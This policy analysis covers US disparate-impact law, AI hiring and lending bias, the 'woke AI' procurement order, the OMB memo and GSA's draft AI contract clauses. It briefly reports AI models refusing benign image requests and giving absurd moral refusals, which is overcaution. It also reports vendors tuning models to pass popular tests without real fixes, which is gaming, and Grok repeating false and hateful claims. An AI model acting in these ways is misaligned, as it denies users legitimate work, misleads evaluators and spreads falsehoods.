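Under these limits, the employer with the résumé screener would probably win. It could argue that it is sensible to look for a steady work history, and the women would have to prove that ignoring gaps would work just as well at no extra cost. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance", according to the Justice Department.

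The worry about incentives has some merit. Banks and colleagues describe an employer that finds a racial gap in its screening model and retrains the model to narrow it. Under the reasoning in *Ricci*, a court could treat the retraining as discrimination, so an employer might take a legal risk by doing what the groups recommend. Bains replies that removing an unjustified barrier doesn't give any group a preference, but legal scholars disagree about whether courts will accept that argument.

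### How the critics answer

Bains wrote before the June opinion, and his reply to the order is convincing. The law does not presume discrimination from every difference in outcomes. The gap has to be significant, the employer can justify it, and Title VII explicitly does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. His reply is a weaker answer to the Office of Legal Counsel, which describes the three steps correctly but objects to how employers respond to them.

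In response to the opinion, Burrows writes that the Justice Department claimed "incorrectly and without evidence" that the law forces employers to favor some groups. "Without evidence" is a little strong, since New Haven threw out its exam. But the office offers no data on how often employers do this, and New Haven lost in court, which suggests that the law already punishes the behavior the office fears.

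*Griggs* is also hard to explain if, as the government argues, disparate impact is only a way to detect likely intent, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that this finding was controversial because the company had segregated its jobs and facilities by race. It also reads "business necessity" loosely enough to include practices that are merely "convenient", which leaves employers very little to prove at the second step.

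Both sides claim support from a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. Bains thinks the ruling rejected the argument that disparate impact is unconstitutional. The office emphasizes the Court's warning that liability based on statistics alone would raise "serious constitutional questions". The decision supports keeping the doctrine with limits, but largely leaves open how strict those limits should be.

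The office relies more heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited claims under the Voting Rights Act to cases that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Burrows objects that the case involved deliberately race-based redistricting and has little to do with race-neutral employment law. Banks and colleagues agree that it doesn't directly change Title VII, but they think the Court could extend the same reasoning to jobs and housing. They note that a majority has since referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time.

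For now, the opinion has limited force because it does not bind courts and cannot override *Griggs* or the 1991 statute. Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that workers can still bring their own suits. The office also left age discrimination out of its analysis, which matters for AI because the judge in the Workday case has preliminarily allowed others to join Mobley's age claim.

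But the opinion will probably make it harder for workers to win complaints at the EEOC, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. Banks and colleagues note that three days after issuing the opinion, the office went further on lending and found no basis for disparate-impact claims in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### Who is left to enforce the law

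The federal agencies that enforce civil rights law have also lost much of their staff. Human Rights Watch's *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026) examined four of them between January 2025 and spring 2026, using public records and more than 40 interviews. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost about 75% of its attorneys, and the EEOC's staff fell to its lowest level in over 40 years. People who called the housing department's discrimination hotline in spring 2025 heard a recording saying the number was no longer in use.

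The law firm Littler counted about 97 substantive lawsuits filed by the EEOC in the 2026 fiscal year, similar to the year before, though it sees a general trend toward fewer. But the agency receives more than 88,000 complaints a year, and it no longer investigates those about disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, its only Democratic commissioner, objected to that policy because AI hiring tools can have "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

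The EEOC may soon have less data too. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which large employers break down their workforce by race and sex, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). The agency has used these reports for 60 years to set priorities and inform some investigations. Lucas argued that they may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify.

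Private lawsuits can't easily make up for all this. A woman rejected by the résumé screener sees only her own result, not the pass rates of 60% and 40%. Mobley had more than 100 rejections as evidence, but most applicants will have much less.

### The turn to states and Congress

Bains wants states to take over some of the work, and Massachusetts has already started. In July 2025, less than three months after Trump signed the disparate-impact order, the state's attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's AI was more likely to deny loans to Black and Hispanic applicants or give them worse terms, and the company agreed to test its models for disparate impact. Colorado and Illinois passed laws in 2024 aimed specifically at discriminatory AI.

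Trump is trying to limit this route too. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, he told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over those laws, and told other agencies to strengthen the argument that federal law overrides them. Bains, who opposes the policy, calls the legal theories "far-fetched". Gibson Dunn, a large corporate law firm, also thought the Justice Department's arguments were unlikely to succeed. But even a weak lawsuit could make a state hesitate, because defending a law costs money.

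The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and 29 other groups made this argument in a July 16 letter to the House Democrats' commission on AI. They asked for a law that would make developers and users of AI liable for disparate impact, require independent bias audits, and let individuals sue. They also asked Congress not to override state AI laws. The groups argued that if victims had to prove intent, companies would have a reason not to find out what their systems do. CDT signed the letter, but the ACLU, EPIC and AI Now did not. This probably doesn't reflect a disagreement, since the ACLU's Anthony Romero sits on the Leadership Conference's board.

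A new AI law would settle the dispute over lending, where the government argues that Congress never provided for disparate impact, but it would not protect the doctrine from the Supreme Court. If the justices decided that the Constitution forbids liability unless discrimination was likely intentional, the ruling would apply to the new law, Title VII and the state laws.

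## What do the groups say about the "woke AI" order?

In July 2025, three months after the disparate-impact order, Trump signed an order about a different kind of bias. The civil rights groups worry mostly about software that treats people unequally. Trump's concern in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) is political slant in what AI tells its users. The order applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only to those that federal agencies buy. Agencies may buy only models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

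- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

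Trump lists what DEI in AI includes but doesn't define it. The list includes suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex, which hardly anyone would defend. But it also includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many researchers study.

Each contract for a language model must require compliance with the principles. If a vendor violates them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order also requires OMB to allow for technical limitations, make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate, and let vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions.

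### The administration's reasons

Trump cites three failures by AI models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) argues that neutral models will give Americans reliable, objective information. Trump accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI, but he thinks it has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

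Government Executive's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) confirms that Trump's first example happened, recalling that Google's image generator drew Founding Fathers and Nazi soldiers as Black. Camille Stewart Gloster, a cybersecurity official under Biden who opposes the order, concedes in *Trump's Order Against 'Woke AI' Will Create Real Harm* (2025) that this was "a real design failure", although she blames Google's rush to market rather than ideology. But two of Trump's three examples involve pictures, while his order mainly covers models that write text. He also mentions no case in which a slanted answer affected an agency's work.

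### Is "woke" AI the real problem?

"There is no such thing as woke AI," Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who runs the technology center at the Leadership Conference, said on the day of the order. She called the order "a license to discriminate for profit" and argued that it ignores the difference between AI that discriminates and AI that works. Her examples of discriminatory AI were models that worsen health care, deny home loans to families who deserve them, or turn away qualified job applicants.

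She is right that the order does little about these harms. A vendor's model could probably comply even if it gave women worse career advice, as long as no one had designed it to do so. But "license" is too strong, because the order does not change civil rights law or cover the software that private lenders and employers use. Developers can also overcorrect for bias, as happened at Google.

By March 2026 the Leadership Conference had backed a more practical proposal, joining the ACLU and four other groups in signing the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), which concerns a draft contract clause based on the order. The groups acknowledged "the legitimate goal" of keeping AI from serving partisan purposes, but wanted to replace the neutrality rule with a requirement that vendors show their systems comply with civil rights laws, such as the Fair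 Housing Act and Title VII. They also pointed out that "DEI" commonly includes practices these laws require, and that checking a model for discrimination may mean examining how it handles race.

This standard would be easier to apply than neutrality because courts have spent decades deciding what counts as discrimination. It wouldn't end the political argument, though, because the government and the groups now disagree about disparate impact, a large part of discrimination law.

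### What the government may demand as a buyer

The First Amendment limits the government's power to control what private companies publish and what the public can read. The government has much more freedom when it buys something for its own use. An agency can ask for a chatbot that keeps to official policy, much as it can decide what to print in its own brochures.

*President Trump's War on "Woke AI" Is a Civil Liberties Nightmare* (2025), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, concedes that the government may buy only services that reflect its views, but argues that it may not use that power to shape the services the public gets. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) raised the same objection on the day Trump signed the order, noting that the Supreme Court has barred the government from using its spending to control contractors' speech outside the contract,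 according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

Suppose a company sells the Labor Department one version of its model and offers the public another that discusses systemic racism at length. The department can probably require its own version to avoid the subject. But if it cancels the contract because of the public version, it is punishing the company for speech outside the contract, and the First Amendment objection becomes strong.

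As written, the order seems permissible, because it applies to the model the agency buys. On a Lawfare podcast, law professor Alan Rozenshtein agreed that a company could offer the public models with other political leanings, and the order would apply only to the one it offered the government. The AI Action Plan, which Trump released the same day, is broader. It recommends contracting only with developers who ensure that their systems are "free from top-down ideological bias", which could cover everything a company sells. EFF lawyer Kit Walsh was responding to this passage when she warned that the government cannot require developers to stop offering other users different ideas (Iyer (2025), in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*).

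The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that supports most of the plan, thinks the policy is unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment, because neither the plan nor the order directly regulates how companies make or use models. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) calls the policy a First Amendment violation, but hardly considers the government's freedom to choose what it buys. R Street's reading is closer to the order's text, although the institute worries that letting officials define "ideological bias" sets a dangerous precedent and contradicts the administration's own view that government should stay out of private platforms' speech.

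The order's effect on the public is hard to predict. EFF expects that changes companies make to win lucrative federal contracts will also reach ordinary users. A former federal AI official told Government Executive that companies might instead build separate models for the government. Much depends on whether companies can comply by rewriting a model's standing instructions, which is much cheaper than retraining it.

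The order's vagueness worries critics on both sides. CDT called neutrality "an impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own purposes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who worked in Biden's science office, made a similar point to Government Executive. R Street said each new administration could redefine bias to target different speech.

A housing official might ask a model why lenders turn down Black applicants more often than white ones. An honest answer would probably mention income, credit history and research on discrimination. That answer would satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but another official could object that it relies on systemic racism, a concept the order lists under DEI. In *Request for Comment*, their joint comments on the draft clause, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) argue that vendors cannot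 comply with a rule that demands neutrality while singling out particular viewpoints as unwelcome.

Brookings gives an example of an official confusing opinion with fact. Missouri's attorney general wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that chatbots had ranked Trump last of five recent presidents on antisemitism. He accused them of disregarding "objective historical facts". He was not enforcing Trump's order, but a federal official could read its neutrality rule the same way.

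CDT, EPIC and their partners also cite a dispute in which the administration used its buying power against a company. Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's model Claude during a standoff between the company and the Pentagon over Claude's possible use for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and nearly a dozen agencies quickly stopped. The dispute wasn't about "woke" answers, so it is weak evidence of how agencies will apply this order, but it makes the fear of political pressure more credible.

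### Will companies stop reducing bias?

EFF also argues that the order will make developers abandon work that reduces racial and gender bias, which will make their models less accurate. It notes that over 90% of the judges in AI-generated images were men, although 34% of real judges are women. Correcting this would make the model more accurate, whereas Google's adjustments made its images less accurate. The truth-seeking principle allows the first kind of correction and rules out the second.

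The order doesn't ban testing for bias. If a developer found that its model recommended less prestigious jobs to people of color, the developer could fix the problem and point out that Trump's description of DEI condemns racial discrimination. Stewart Gloster exaggerates when she writes of entire concepts, including climate science, being "banned from the training loop", since the order restricts purchases and doesn't mention climate.

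A chilling effect is still plausible, since a cautious company lawyer who sees "unconscious bias" on the order's list of dogmas may well advise doing less about it, or at least not documenting the work. But EFF and Stewart Gloster made their predictions within weeks of the order, and neither names a company that had cut back its work on bias.

### The AI Action Plan and its rival

The Action Plan is mostly about speeding up the development and use of AI. The groups objected especially to two of its proposals. One would limit federal AI funding for states whose regulations might make that funding less effective. The other would remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023.

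Cody Venzke of the ACLU warned that the edits could "preclude AI developers from considering discriminatory and unfair harms". That is unlikely because the framework is voluntary, even for federal agencies. R Street also found that the framework doesn't contain the terms "misinformation" or "climate change". The edits could still matter to companies that follow the framework, because they would no longer see a reminder to consider diversity.

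Venzke's objection on state laws was stronger. The Senate had just voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, and he accused Trump of pursuing the same goal without Congress. He described the plan as "cutting off" AI funds to states with robust protections. The plan's wording is less drastic, but it lets agencies decide which state rules are a hindrance.

CDT's vice president of policy, Samir Jain, said the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth", but he praised the AI Action Plan's support for openly available models, better evaluations and security. CDT responded to the "woke AI" order immediately, and in August 2025 it published two analyses, one of which argued that no one can technically define or measure ideological neutrality. In EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), director Alan Butler called the plan a gift to Big Tech. EPIC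 also worried about an instruction to the Federal Trade Commission to set aside enforcement actions that unduly burden AI innovation. EPIC's statement that day did not discuss the "woke AI" order, which it criticized in the joint comments the following April.

The AI Now Institute was more concerned with who had shaped the plan. Shortly before the plan's release, it and more than 90 other organizations launched a "People's AI Action Plan". AI Now's directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, said the official plan served companies that want AI "used on us, not by us". The coalition wants teachers, workers, health care providers and affected communities to decide where AI is used, and to be able to reject some uses. CDT and EPIC joined, but the list of members does not include the ACLU or the Leadership Conference.

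The rival plan states shared aims, such as public well-being and a sustainable future, and leaves concrete policies to the member groups. This made it easy for unions, environmental groups and privacy advocates to sign, but it also means there is no detailed alternative to compare with Trump's plan.

Kak predicted that the official plan would come "straight from Big Tech's mouth", according to AI Now Institute's *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*. Industry groups welcomed the plan warmly. Her description fits the "woke AI" order less well, since the software trade group BSA later said the order's principles were infeasible to implement.

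### OMB's milder instructions

OMB issued its instructions on December 11, 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. In memo M-26-04, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a "card" summarizing the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores;
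- guides or other resources for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Agencies may ask for more, including the model's standing instructions, what its filters block and the results of bias tests. Where feasible, they should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

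Much of this is ordinary paperwork, which is partly why the memo seemed milder than the order. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* noted that "woke" appears only in the title of Trump's order, and that the guidance reads more like rules for high-risk contracts. Vought also leaves out the words "such as DEI" when he restates the neutrality principle. His interest in bias tests should reassure developers who fear testing will count against them, but Trump's original wording remains in force.

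Agencies may ask whether a vendor has changed its model to comply with state or foreign regulations. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its cosigners objected to a similar requirement in the draft clause because companies might remove civil rights protections to avoid reporting them. This optional disclosure could have the same effect. Companies that do business in Colorado or Europe would still have to obey the law there, so they would most likely remove protections that they could limit to those markets.

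Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, thinks the memo is too weak. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) calls its aims "great principles" but objects that vendors largely evaluate their own models. They choose how much detail to put in their documents and can tune a model to do well on popular tests without fixing how it behaves in practice. She wants independent evaluations. Her criticism is mostly fair, but OMB's earlier purchasing memo still applies, and by her account it requires independent evaluation.

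She also objects that complaints go to the vendor, which has an obvious conflict of interest. The memo requires agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations but gives the public no similar channel.

Hickok's best example is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Her group and others told OMB that Grok had promoted claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust denial talking points. Both seem to clearly violate the truth-seeking principle, yet the administration kept expanding Grok's use. OMB asks agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", or at the latest before extending them. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, so agencies could be using Grok without those terms until early 2027.

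Hickok wants the government to enforce neutrality properly, while CDT thinks no one can measure it. Both have a point, because a tester can ask a model for the same joke about a Democrat and a Republican and compare the results, but no test can settle whether an answer about systemic racism is ideological.

### From memo to contract in 2026

The clearest evidence of how agencies are applying the rules is a contract clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) published in draft in March 2026 and revised in June. The comparison of the two versions draws on two law firms' accounts, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

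| | Order, July 2025 | OMB memo, December 2025 | GSA draft, March 2026 | GSA draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names DEI as a dogma | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Vendor's duty | Comply with the principles | Comply and provide documents | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Ensure compliance |
| How the government checks | Left to OMB and agencies | Mainly the vendor's documents | Its own unannounced tests | Its own unannounced tests |
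| Chance to fix a violation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, after written notice |
| Cost of removing the model | Vendor pays | As in the order | Vendor pays | Vendor pays, up to a cap |

The March draft was harsher than Trump's order, which had promised vendors time to fix a violation. The draft would also have let the government use AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. The ACLU, CDT, EPIC and others warned that this would override safety limits and make mass surveillance easier. GSA dropped both provisions in June, after industry also objected strongly.

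In August, EPIC (2026), CDT, EFF and the technology and justice group Upturn called the new draft substantially improved but still asked GSA to delete the "unbiased AI" rule. They were mainly concerned that the government could judge models by its own benchmarks without having defined the principles. Under the June draft, GSA would have to reveal those benchmarks only after using them against a vendor. GSA does not appear to have issued a final clause since.
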